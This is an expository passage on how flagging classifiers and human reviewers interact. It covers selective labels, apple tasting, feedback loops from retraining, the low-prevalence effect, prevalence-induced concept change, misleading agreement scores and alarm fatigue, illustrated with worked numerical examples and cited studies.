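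In general, retraining can remove a group of false alarms only if the share that reviewers wrongly confirm is below the threshold probability. That means fewer than one in 1,001 at a cost ratio of 1,000, and fewer than one in 20,001 at a ratio of 20,000. The worse a miss is assumed to be, the more accurate reviewers must be, and people judging ambiguous cases are unlikely to be that accurate.

This calculation assumes that the reviewers' errors are spread evenly over the false alarms, but they are probably concentrated in the harmless cases that most resemble real ones, such as a chemistry student's question that could have come from someone making a weapon. The retrained classifier would then clear the obviously harmless cases and keep flagging the lookalikes. The flags that reviewers correctly reject, about 98,990 at the wide setting, give the next classifier many examples of cases that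 look suspicious but are harmless. Anthropic, for example, has retrained its safety classifiers on false alarms.

### Cases whose outcome nobody learns

Even reviewers who make no mistakes can label only the cases they see. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, describes this difficulty using bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant will fail to return only if the judge releases them. Judges release defendants who seem safe, so the defendants with known outcomes are not a random sample. In a flagging system, the known outcomes come instead from cases that seemed dangerous.

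Medical researchers have long known a version of this problem as verification bias. As *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) recounts, estimates of a test's accuracy are biased when doctors establish the true diagnosis only for patients they selected for further examination. In the million-case example, the narrow setting misses ten real events, but nobody examines those cases. The classifier flagged every known event, so its measured sensitivity is 100%. Lowering the threshold also appears pointless, because the record contains no missed events.

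If designers treat the unflagged cases as harmless, the ten missed events teach the next classifier to miss similar ones. If they leave those cases out of training, the next classifier trains only on suspicious cases. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that such a model estimates how likely an event is given that somebody already thought the case worth examining, rather than how likely it is among all cases. At the narrow setting, 0.9% of examined cases are real events, 90 times the true base rate.

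How much this matters depends on who chose the cases to examine. If the classifier alone chose them, the labels above the threshold fairly represent cases with the same recorded features, and the next classifier has to extrapolate only to cases below it. If a person chose them, partly using information missing from the record, such as a caller's tone of voice, even the labels above the threshold may be unrepresentative. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds that the data may then give only a range for how well a new policy would perform. To get a single estimate, the paper assumes that selection depends only on recorded features and that every kind of case has some chance of being selected. A fixed threshold violates the second assumption because cases below it have no chance of being selected.

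Lakkaraju and colleagues' solution, contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a stricter one, with a similar caseload, releases 70. An evaluator takes the lenient judge's 90, removes the 20 that the model rates riskiest, and counts how many of the remaining 70 failed to return. All of those outcomes are known, so the evaluator can compare the model's failure rate with the stricter judge's. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes newer methods that Ben-Michael and colleagues tested in criminal justice.

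Contraction can estimate the results of a stricter policy from data collected under a more lenient one, but not the reverse. When the threshold is low, reviewers examine every case that a higher threshold would have flagged, so their findings include everything the higher threshold would have caught. Data collected at a high threshold lacks reviews of the additional cases that a lower one would have flagged.

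### Apple tasting

Learning theorists call this problem apple tasting. A learner sees a series of apples, some of them rotten, and can find out whether an apple is rotten only by tasting it. Flagging a case corresponds to tasting an apple when a classifier learns the truth only about the cases it flags.

*Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) shows how much harder it is to learn a rare danger when the learner finds out the truth only about cases it flags. Suppose there are infinitely many kinds of case and exactly one is dangerous. A learner that always finds out the truth needs to miss the dangerous kind only once. A learner that finds out only about flagged cases can miss it repeatedly without knowing, and its expected number of mistakes grows with the square root of the number of cases it sees. If instead every kind but one is dangerous, this learner can flag everything and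 make only one mistake before it knows the exception.

An earlier result by Helmbold and colleagues, which Raman and colleagues describe, puts a limit on the cost of the missing feedback. Suppose a learner with full feedback would make at most M₊ false alarms and M₋ misses before it had learned the rule. With apple-tasting feedback over T cases, a modified version makes at most

M₊ + 2√(T × M₋)

mistakes on average. If M₊ and M₋ are both 10 and there are a million cases, the limit rises from 20 mistakes to about 6,300.

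The square root comes from a trade-off between false alarms and misses. The modified learner flags a random share a of the cases it would otherwise leave alone, which produces up to a × T extra false alarms. Each error the learner needs to discover occurs about 1/a times before a random flag exposes it, which leads to M₋/a misses. The sum of the extra false alarms and the misses is smallest when a is √(M₋/T), or about 0.3% here. With only 100 real events in a million cases, the misses could never reach the thousands, but the learning is just as slow. Flagging a random 0.3% of the cases below the narrow threshold would uncover one of its missed events about once in every 32 million cases.

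Random flags are not strictly necessary. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* presents a learner that uses no randomness and whose number of mistakes grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number of cases. But learners with and without randomness both have to flag some cases that do not seem to warrant it.

### When a lower threshold improves the data

A low threshold therefore has an advantage as well as a drawback. With perfect reviewers, the wide setting would add eight correct positive labels and no wrong ones. If reviewers confirmed 90% of real events and fewer than about one in 12,500 false alarms, it would still add more correct positives than wrong ones.

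The labels gained from a low threshold are most valuable early on, when there is the most time left to use them. Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, studied a simplified case that ignores differences between individuals and weighs the losses incurred while learning against later benefits. The best policy in that case starts with a loose threshold and tightens it as labels accumulate. This supports giving a new classifier a low threshold and raising it later.

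De-Arteaga and colleagues found a limit to the benefit in records of 83,311 referrals to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, between 2010 and 2014, with more than 800 variables for each. The county knew whether a child was later placed outside the home only for referrals that call workers chose to investigate. The researchers trained one model to predict the workers' decisions and another to predict placement among investigated cases. The two models largely agreed that the cases workers confidently dismissed carried a low risk.

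The researchers then altered the labels to imitate workers who investigate on slight suspicion and so catch nearly all the real cases, along with many harmless ones. This time the placement model failed on the cases that workers had confidently and correctly dismissed, because it had never seen any like them. Tests on only the investigated cases did not reveal the failure. In the million-case example, even the wide setting leaves about 900,000 ordinary cases unexamined. A classifier trained only on the examined cases could raise false alarms on many of those 900,000.

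As a remedy, De-Arteaga and colleagues took the cases that workers had less than a 5% chance of investigating, labeled them harmless, and added them to the training data. This corrected the model in the altered data and made little difference in the real data. The remedy depends on experts being right whenever they consistently dismiss a kind of case. That may be reasonable for familiar forms of neglect, but it is riskier for a new kind of attack, which everyone might dismiss because nobody has seen it before.

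### Responses that change the outcome

A hospital may know what happened to every patient and still end up with misleading labels. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital. When a patient's high score leads to follow-up care that prevents a return, the prediction turns out false. A model retrained on that record learns that similar patients were safe, just as it would from records of prevented suicide attempts.

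Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated this process in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, using records of 130,000 patients from two hospital systems. In one scenario, they divided intensive-care records into ten periods, trained a model on one period to predict death, and simulated its use in the next. They then relabeled a fixed share of the correctly predicted deaths as survivals, as if treatment had saved those patients. After each period they retrained the model, with its threshold set to catch 90% of deaths.

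When treatment prevented just 5% of correctly predicted deaths, one retraining raised the false alarm rate from 56% to 73% and lowered the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74. Performance mostly stabilised after two or three retrainings. Averaged over all the retrainings, the false alarm rate was 40% when treatment prevented none of these deaths, 52% when it prevented 5%, and 59% when it prevented half.

The sudden drop at 5% is surprisingly large. If 95 of every 100 predicted deaths are still labelled correctly, a retrained model should underestimate the risk of flagged patients by only about a twentieth. But the simulation also changed the outcomes of 1% of correctly cleared patients from survival to death, to represent neglect of patients with low scores. These deaths are hard to predict, so a model that must still catch 90% of deaths has to lower its threshold to reach them. Vaid and colleagues write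 that retraining does damage even with little or no neglect, but the headline figures do not separate the effect of neglect from the effect of wrong labels among flagged patients. In the version published in 2023, one retraining reduced the share of survivors left unflagged by between 9% and 39%. The rise from 56% to 73% in the share of survivors flagged is at the top of that range.

The damage can also spread to other models. In a second scenario, Vaid and colleagues simulated a model that helped doctors prevent kidney injury, which can lead to death, and then used the resulting records to train a new model to predict death. Of 1,074 deaths in the new model's training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury. When doctors acted successfully on half of the first model's correct predictions, 185 of those deaths were no longer in the data, and the new model's false alarm rate rose from 37% to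 46%.

Simple corrections had limited success. Telling the model which patients had received a response made it rely too heavily on that information, and it performed worse on new patients. Removing those patients from the data made the real events even rarer. Removal would be especially harmful for a catastrophe classifier, because it would discard the events that the classifier caught and people then prevented.

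### Predictions that make themselves true

Some responses to a prediction make the predicted outcome more likely. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule for ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The rule denies ECMO to patients with less than a 10% predicted chance of survival, which might include people with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. More of these patients then die, partly because they did not get ECMO. If the technology later improves enough to save such patients, the hospital will not find out because it no longer uses ECMO on them.

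van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when such harm escapes the usual accuracy checks. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises once people use it, and harmful if it worsens outcomes for some group. Their main example is a clinic that reserves palliative radiotherapy for cancer patients with slow-growing tumours, because those patients live longest. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The policy withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped, their survival falls, and the gap between the groups widens. The model now separates long survivors from short ones better than before.

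The same thing can happen when a flag triggers an intervention. Suppose half of all patients have a 20% risk and the other half a 5% risk, and nobody has been treated yet. A model that separates the two groups has an AUROC of 0.67. If the hospital treats the flagged half and reduces their risk to 10%, the AUROC falls to 0.59. If the treatment instead raises their risk to 30%, the AUROC rises to 0.72. A hospital that judged the model by its AUROC would withdraw it when the treatment helped patients and keep it when the treatment harmed them.

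In numerical experiments with moderate treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised the AUROC by more than 0.1. They also proved that a model which is calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for deciding treatment, because its probabilities stay correct only if nobody's treatment changed or the changes made no difference. Their proofs assume a single yes-or-no patient feature and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. For real hospitals, they recommend randomly assigning some caregivers to use the model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

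### Where repeated retraining leads

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Performative Prediction*. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data that result from its use produces the same model.

These numbers illustrate one of their examples. Suppose a group has a 70% risk of some outcome when the model predicts 50%, and each percentage point added to the prediction raises the actual risk by 0.2 points. The first retraining gives a prediction of 70%, which raises the actual risk to 74%. Further retraining gives predictions of 74% and then 74.8%, and they eventually settle at 75%. If a higher prediction instead brings more help and lowers the risk by the same amount, the predictions settle at about 66.7%. That figure is correct as long as the help continues, but it understates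 the risk the group would face without it.

In both versions, the effect of the starting model shrinks to a fifth with each retraining, while the part of the risk that does not depend on the model remains. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) argues that this happens more widely, and that retraining moves towards the factors in outcomes that are independent of the model, even when they are weaker than the model's own influence. This is evidence that feedback loops do not have to amplify themselves or collapse. However, the independent factors have to appear in the labels. If an organisation records every unflagged case as harmless, those labels come from the classifier itself and contain no independent information.

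A retraining loop can also settle on wrong estimates. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulated a recommender system whose suggestions made people more or less likely to show interest in an item. The retrained model started without bias, then drifted for about 10,000 steps before it stabilised. By then its estimates of people's real interests were about 0.2 too high for one group and 0.2 too low for another, on a scale from 0 to 1.

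Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the data change little enough when the model changes, and if the loss is smooth and has a sharp enough minimum. If any of these conditions fails, convergence is not guaranteed, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) confirms. A threshold can easily break the first condition, because a tiny change in a score can turn the whole response on or off.

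Suppose a hospital flags patients for treatment if their estimated risk is at least 1%, and one group has a risk of 1.5% that treatment halves to 0.75%. After a period of treatment, the retrained model estimates 0.75% and stops flagging the group, so the hospital stops treating these patients. Their risk returns to 1.5%, and the next model flags them again. This cycle continues as long as the designers retrain only on the latest period. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of how medical models degrade, cites evidence that retraining on the full history is more robust. In this example, the estimate would then settle at around 1%, but the group would still go untreated about a third of the time.

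**Drift towards flagging more.** Retraining can increase the number of flags when the classifier extends reviewers' mistakes to similar cases. Suppose the classifier flags a fifth of a group of harmless cases that the retrained version cannot tell apart. If reviewers wrongly confirm 1% of the flagged cases, 0.2% of the group has a positive label. At a cost ratio of 1,000, the threshold is about 0.1%, which is below 0.2%, so the retrained classifier flags the entire group. Flags spread in this way whenever the share of the group already flagged, multiplied by the rate of wrong confirmations, exceeds the threshold. Leaving unflagged cases out of training makes this worse, because 1% of the group's training cases are then labelled positive, however few the classifier flagged. A fixed sensitivity target also adds flags when the labels become harder to predict, as they did in Vaid and colleagues'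 simulation.

**Drift towards flagging less.** The same sensitivity target has the opposite effect when people learn the outcomes of only the flagged cases. Suppose the designers choose a threshold that catches 90% of known events, and reviewers make no mistakes. By the next cycle, the known events are the 90% that the classifier flagged, so a threshold that catches 90% of those catches only 81% of all events. True sensitivity falls to 73% after two retrainings and 53% after five, although sensitivity measured on known events stays at 90%. Successful prevention also reduces flags if the designers keep the threshold at a fixed probability, because the retrained model underestimates the risk of the people it helped to protect. Vaid and colleagues' retrained mortality models tended to underestimate risk.

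Almost all of this evidence comes from theory or simulation. Vaid and colleagues used real patient records but simulated the model's effects, and De-Arteaga and colleagues found the clear failure only after altering the labels. The problem has come up in practice with SPARRA, a score that predicts emergency hospital admissions in Scotland. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* explains that family doctors could already see the third version's scores, and may have acted on them, when the developers were preparing the fourth. This shows how one version could distort the next, but not how large the distortion was. To measure it, a health service would need a record of which predictions doctors acted on. Vaid and colleagues warn that without such records, the true effect of a deployed model may be impossible to recover.

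## How reviewers' standards shift

Real reviewers are less consistent than those in the million-case example, who confirm 90% of real events and 1% of harmless cases at both settings of the classifier. How much evidence real reviewers want before confirming a case depends on how often they see real events, what they hear about their mistakes, what they expect when a case is flagged, and what they are instructed to do when unsure.

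### Ability and criterion

Signal detection theory describes a reviewer with two numbers. The first, d′ (d-prime), measures how well the reviewer can tell real events from harmless cases. The second, the criterion c, measures how much evidence the reviewer wants before saying yes. If H is the share of real events that the reviewer confirms and F is the share of harmless cases that the reviewer confirms, then

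d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A positive c means the reviewer leans towards "no". The reviewers in the million-case example have a d′ of 3.6 and a c of 0.5. Better training or better evidence can raise d′, but changing c reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, just as moving a classifier's threshold does.

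Suppose the evidence from real and harmless cases follows two bell curves of equal width, and p is the share of real events among the cases the reviewer sees. The expected cost is then lowest when

**c = [ln((1 − p) / p) − ln(cost ratio)] / d′**

The base rate appears here, unlike in the threshold formula, because c applies to the evidence in a case and not to a finished probability. Rarity raises the best criterion and costly misses lower it. For a reviewer with a d′ of 2:

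| Share of cases that are real | Cost ratio | Best c | Real events confirmed | Harmless cases confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 1% | 1 | 2.3 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 50% | 100 | −2.3 | 99.9% | 90% |
| 1% | 100 | 0 | 84% | 16% |

If both errors are equally bad and 1% of cases are real, this reviewer should reject nine in ten real events. Making a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm almost exactly cancels the effect of rarity. People do not seem to give the two equal weight. In the search experiments in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rarity affected performance more than reward did when the two conflicted, although higher rewards for rare targets did help people find them.

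Even reviewers who adjust correctly can undo the benefit of a lower classifier threshold. Real events make up 0.9% of flags at the narrow setting and 0.1% at the wide one, so reviewers who keep the same cost ratio should raise their criterion by about 0.6. They would then confirm 75% of the flagged real events and 0.16% of the flagged harmless cases. At the wide setting, that comes to 73 real events and about 160 harmless cases, compared with 81 and 100 at the narrow setting. The wide setting is worse on both counts, although the classifier catches more real events. Reviewers who know only that a case was flagged have to treat high-scoring and low-scoring cases alike. They could avoid the loss by looking at the classifier's score and requiring less evidence when it is high.

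### Missing what is rare

In visual search experiments, people do the classifier's job themselves, looking for a target among distractors, such as a knife in an X-ray of a bag. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect, where "prevalence" means base rate.

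Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this shift by adding 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to a hospital's normal screening over nine months. Fourteen radiologists took part. The added cases raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising one as a test. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a single sitting, so half the cases they saw had cancer.

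| | In the clinic (about 1% cancers) | In the laboratory (50% cancers) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy women wrongly recalled | 20% | 27% |

Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, all six laboratory readers found seven, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so the images contained enough evidence to detect them. The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the base rate, but Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

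By the formulas above, c rose from −0.3 in the laboratory to 0.2 in the clinic, while d′ fell from 1.8 to 1.4. The radiologists may therefore also have become somewhat worse at telling the cases apart, but the pooled rates come from too few cases to settle this. At a base rate of 1%, these rates mean about 39 fewer false alarms for each additional missed cancer. That trade did more harm than good if a missed cancer is more than about 39 times as bad as an unnecessary recall. The true trade may have been worse, because the fall in false alarms was not statistically significant.

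Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a 2013 study in which airport screeners searched five sets of bag X-rays for guns, knives and bombs, which were rare in every set but the fourth. The screeners found a larger share of them in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, where the objects were rare again.

Reviewers can miss rare kinds of target even when targets in general are common. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who often sees ordinary threats of violence could likewise overlook the one message about a pathogen.

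*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity shifted the criterion towards "no" by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, but did not reliably change d′. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. The true effect may be smaller, since small studies tended to report the largest shifts and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data. Most of the experiments used base rates of 2% to 5%, far higher than those of many catastrophes.

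People also stop searching sooner when targets are rare. A leading account therefore proposes that each searcher has two thresholds, one for how much evidence they need to identify a target and one for how long they search. A reviewer reading a long conversation could miss a real event by judging the dangerous passage too leniently or by stopping before they reach it.

### Seeing more of what is rare

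Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found the opposite effect. They showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. Half the dots came from the blue end throughout for one group, while for the other that share fell from 50% to 6% after the first 200 dots. By the end, the second group was calling dots blue that it had earlier called not blue.

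The effect persisted despite several attempts to remove it. It appeared when the experimenters said in advance that blue dots would become rarer, and when the change was sudden. Asking people to stay consistent did not weaken it. Offering $10 to the five most consistent participants weakened it but did not eliminate it. When blue dots became more common instead, people called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue.

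Two further experiments came closer to a reviewer's work. In one, 48 participants looked for threatening faces among 800 computer-generated ones. As threatening faces became rarer, participants began to judge more neutral faces as threats. In the other, participants acted as members of an ethics board and decided whether to allow each of 240 proposed studies. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

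One explanation is that people judge each case against the others they have been seeing. A bluish-purple dot looks bluer when most of the other dots are purple. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) supports this explanation by citing later work by Levari, in which the effect shrank or disappeared when the range of the rarer category expanded as that category became rarer, so that ambiguous cases kept their relative position.

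Other tests have had mixed results. In 2024, Clearer Thinking, which repeats published psychology experiments, tried to reproduce a finding that young women judge more bodies overweight as thin bodies become more common. It found no significant effect among 201 participants, while the original study had found a strong one among 419. According to the replication report, the cause was the design used in both studies, which rarely showed participants bodies in the range where judgments were most likely to shift. The failed replication is therefore weak evidence against the effect.

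In *Biased judgments of emotion are resistant to changes in the prevalence of anger*, McDonagh and Sweeny (2025) had people judge faces as happy or angry when 75% or 25% of them were angry. Participants leaned towards "angry" about equally in both conditions, whether or not the experimenters told them the proportions. The faces appeared for only a tenth of a second and participants had to choose between two emotions, so this was not a direct replication, but it suggests that changing the base rate will not change every kind of judgment.

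### What decides the direction

Rarity made Wolfe's searchers say "yes" too seldom and Levari's participants say it too often. Much of the difference comes from whether people learn if they were right. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021), people judged the same kind of blue and purple dots twice, once with feedback after every answer and once without. Each time, the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%. As blue became rare, people called fewer dots blue with feedback and more without it. Their ability to tell the colors apart hardly changed in either case.

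Lyu and colleagues suggest that feedback changes what people notice. People who get feedback see that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, simply because there are more chances to make them, so they become stricter. People without feedback see only a long run of "no" answers, suspect they have become too strict, and start saying "yes" more often.

Earlier experience also affects reviewers' standards. In a second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who did the round with feedback first stayed strict in the round without it, and their category did not widen. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin-lesion images, also found that the base rate and feedback in one series of images affected decisions in the next.

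Widening is the less dependable of the two effects. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked novices and medical professionals to pick out abnormal white blood cells as their share fell from 50% to 20%. With feedback, both groups became stricter, the professionals less so. Without feedback, neither showed much change in either direction. From this and earlier work, widening seems most likely when people get no feedback, do not know the base rate and have no clear standard for the category. Knowing that targets are rare can make people strict even without feedback, as it probably did for the radiologists. (The warning in Levari's experiment told people that blue dots would become rarer, but not how rare.)

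Reviewers of dangerous requests or threats seldom learn what happened afterwards, and categories such as "concerning" are vague. Both conditions make reviewers more likely to widen these categories, especially new reviewers who trained on a set with many harmful examples and then move to a live queue with almost none. Experienced reviewers who know that nearly every flag is false are more likely to miss real events. Standards within a single team can therefore drift in opposite directions.

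Feedback that covers only misses can reverse the low-prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography experiment by Kunar and colleagues in which exaggerated reports of missed cancers made people too ready to say "yes", even though cancers were rare. An organisation that contacts its reviewers only after a disaster gives them similarly one-sided feedback.

Small shifts in the reviewers' criterion matter because harmless cases are so numerous. At the wide setting, the original reviewers confirm 88 real events and 1,000 harmless cases. If they lower their criterion by 0.5, they confirm 94 real events and about 3,400 harmless cases, and if they raise it by 0.5, they confirm 77 and about 240. Either shift changes the positive labels that the next classifier learns from, even though the reviewers' ability has not changed. None of these experiments tested content moderators, and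 the experiments on widening used base rates of 6% or more, so the size of the shift in a real queue is uncertain.

### How a flag biases the reviewer

Reviewers also know that an automated system has already flagged the case as suspicious. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Anchoring is the tendency to keep a judgment too close to a number or opinion seen earlier. A reviewer who reads "risk score: 92" before opening a conversation may be subject to both.

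A flag is evidence, so a reviewer is right to give it some weight. At the narrow setting, the classifier is 90 times as likely to flag a real event as a harmless case, so a flag raises the probability from one in 10,000 to 0.9%. The mistake is to count the same evidence twice. Suppose a phrase about poisoning a water supply triggered the flag. A reviewer who treats the phrase as independent confirmation, with the same weight as the flag, multiplies the odds by 90 again and puts the probability at about 45%, when it is still 0.9%. A higher estimate would require evidence the classifier did not use, such as an earlier message showing that the user had bought the chemicals.

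Reviewers' expectations can change their verdicts. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe cite a study that gave three groups of radiologists different information about how common disease was in the same set of chest X-rays. The radiologists' sensitivity did not change significantly, but they became worse at clearing healthy patients. A classifier's flag could have a similar effect by suggesting that the case comes from a dangerous group. It could also draw the reviewer's attention to the highlighted passage, so that they miss a danger elsewhere in the conversation that the classifier did not detect.

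This bias pushes reviewers towards confirming flags, but long experience of false alarms pushes them towards dismissing flags. The balance probably depends on how reliable the classifier seems. An organisation could measure the effect of the flag by showing some reviewers a set of cases with the flags and scores, showing others the same cases without them, and comparing the verdicts.

### "When in doubt, mark it harmful"

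Some labeling instructions set the criterion directly by telling reviewers to mark a case as harmful when they are unsure. Suppose reviewers see 10,000 flags from the wide setting, of which 10 are real. They are sure, correctly, that 9,600 are harmless and five are real. Of the 395 they are unsure about, five are real.

Under the rule, reviewers confirm all 395 uncertain cases. That catches the remaining five real events and adds 390 wrong confirmations, or 78 for each extra event caught. The rule is right if confirming a case only leads to a second look and a miss is more than 78 times as bad as an unneeded second look.

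However, the same verdict makes a bad training label, because only 1.3% of the uncertain cases are real and the record labels them all the same way as an obvious attack. The rule already accounts for the high cost of a miss, but the record doesn't show this. Designers who train on these labels and then set a low threshold to account for that cost are counting it twice, just as they would by combining heavy weights with a low threshold. Recording "unsure" as a separate answer would let the organisation act cautiously without training the classifier to treat every doubtful case as real.

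The rule also magnifies concept widening. If obvious attacks become rarer and reviewers begin to have doubts about another 395 harmless cases, the number of positive labels nearly doubles, from 400 to 795, but reviewers catch no more attacks. This happens even though the written instruction has not changed and every reviewer still follows it.

### Why agreement scores hide the drift

Organisations that check reviewers by their overall rate of positive labels can miss even large errors. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) reports that the language model Zephyr labeled 43.0% of a set of tweets as hate speech, exactly matching the true share. But it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly marked 23.9% of the harmless ones. In 1,000 such tweets, it would miss about 136 hateful ones and wrongly mark about as many harmless ones. These errors cancel only because hateful tweets were so common in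 the set. If one tweet in 1,000 were hateful, the model would mark about 24% of all tweets as hate speech at the same error rates.

Machine annotators may not drift in the same direction as people. Albrecht and Spektor trained a small neural network on a sequence in which one category became rare. The network then favored the common category and found only 61% of the rare cases in an unbalanced test. Training that minimizes the total number of errors tends to have this effect. But their network had only one hidden unit, so the result is weak evidence about large language models, whose verdicts also depend on the instructions they receive.

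Another common check is to give the same cases to two reviewers and count how often they agree. Since two people who say "no" to almost everything will agree by chance, researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two reviewers would agree if each gave the same number of positive verdicts but assigned them to cases at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The table shows four pairs of reviewers, each judging 10,000 cases.

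| Pair of reviewers | Real cases | Real cases each confirms | Harmless cases each confirms | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviewers, balanced sample | 5,000 | 4,500 | 50 | 90% | 0.80 |
| Original reviewers, rare events | 10 | 9 | 100 | 98% | 0.07 |
| Both have widened the category | 10 | 10 | 330 | 99.4% | 0.91 |
| Both reject everything | 10 | 0 | 0 | 100% | Undefined |

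The first two rows describe equally able reviewers who make their errors independently. When real events become rare, raw agreement rises because so many cases are easy to reject. Kappa collapses because chance agreement is 97.8% and the reviewers' few wrong confirmations rarely fall on the same cases. A reader who saw only one of these measures could wrongly conclude that the reviewers had improved, in the case of raw agreement, or had become almost useless, in the case of kappa.

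In the third row, both reviewers have widened the category in the same way. Both wrongly confirm the same 300 harmless cases, and each wrongly confirms another 30 that the other rejects. About 97% of their positive labels are wrong, compared with 92% for the original reviewers, but kappa has risen from 0.07 to 0.91. In the last row, the reviewers agree on every case and miss every real event. Kappa is then undefined (zero divided by zero), and a dashboard that shows only raw agreement would show 100%.

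Agreement measures whether reviewers share a standard, so if their standards drift together, agreement can stay the same or even rise. Giving reviewers some of their own old cases again would reveal a change over time, much as Levari and colleagues compared judgments of the same colors at the start and end of their experiment. That comparison cannot show which standard was better. For that, an organisation needs cases whose true answer it knows from another source, as Evans and colleagues knew from biopsies which of their hidden mammograms showed cancer. It also has to report error rates separately for real and harmless cases.

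## Alarm fatigue and the weakening of human oversight

Reviewers whose standards drift still read the flags, but many people who receive flags silence them, leave them for later or approve them unread. An alarm, or alert, is a flag that reaches the person who is supposed to act on it, such as a nurse or a train controller. Alarm fatigue is the weakening of people's response to alarms that are frequent and mostly false.

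The term "alarm fatigue" covers three causes that call for different remedies. People may discount an alarm because they know it is usually false. They may be overloaded with more alarms than they have time to answer. Or they may habituate, responding less to a signal simply because it is repeated, whatever they believe about its accuracy. Researchers often call the loss of response after many false alarms the cry-wolf effect, but that name does not specify which cause is responsible.

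### Why sensitivity on paper overstates protection

If a classifier flags 98% of events but staff act on only half of its flags, the system stops about 49% of events. A classifier that flags only 90% stops up to 72% if staff act on 80% of its flags. In the million-case example, these response rates would leave 51 of the 100 real events unstopped at the wide setting and 28 at the narrow one. To stop as many events as at the narrow setting, staff at the wide setting would have to act on about 73% of their flags, or 73,500 flags compared with 8,100 at the narrow setting.

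This calculation assumes that staff ignore real and false flags at the same rate. If they can sometimes tell the two apart, they miss fewer real events than the response rate implies.

Discounting can cause a much sharper drop. Suppose a nurse considers a missed event 500 times as bad as a needless response and knows nothing about a case except that the alarm went off. The nurse should then answer every alarm at the narrow setting, which raises about 111 false alarms per catch, and none at the wide setting, which raises about 1,020. Lowering the threshold would therefore cut the number of events stopped from 90 to zero, even though the nurse acted rationally. The nurse's cost ratio may also be lower than the designers', because each needless response takes the nurse's time and the nurse may never hear about a miss.

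Overload, by contrast, causes missed events because reviewers don't have time to read every flag. If they have time for 10,000, they can read nearly all the flags from the narrow setting and reach about 89 real events. At the wide setting they can read only a tenth of the flags, and if they pick at random they reach about 10 real events. Reading the highest-scoring flags first would bring the number back to about 89, but no higher.

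### Experiments on ignored alarms

In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) gave 138 students a computer task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The rest answered either all the alarms or none. More urgent alarms and harder tasks changed the response rates only modestly. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) reported the same split.

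Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is a poor strategy when nothing distinguishes one alarm from another. If 25% of alarms are true, a person who answers a random quarter of them makes the right decision 62.5% of the time and catches only a quarter of the real events flagged. Ignoring every alarm would be right 75% of the time, and answering every alarm would catch all the flagged events. One of those two policies does at least as well as matching at any cost ratio. At the narrow setting, where the PPV is 0.9%, people who matched would stop, on average, fewer than one of the 90 flagged events.

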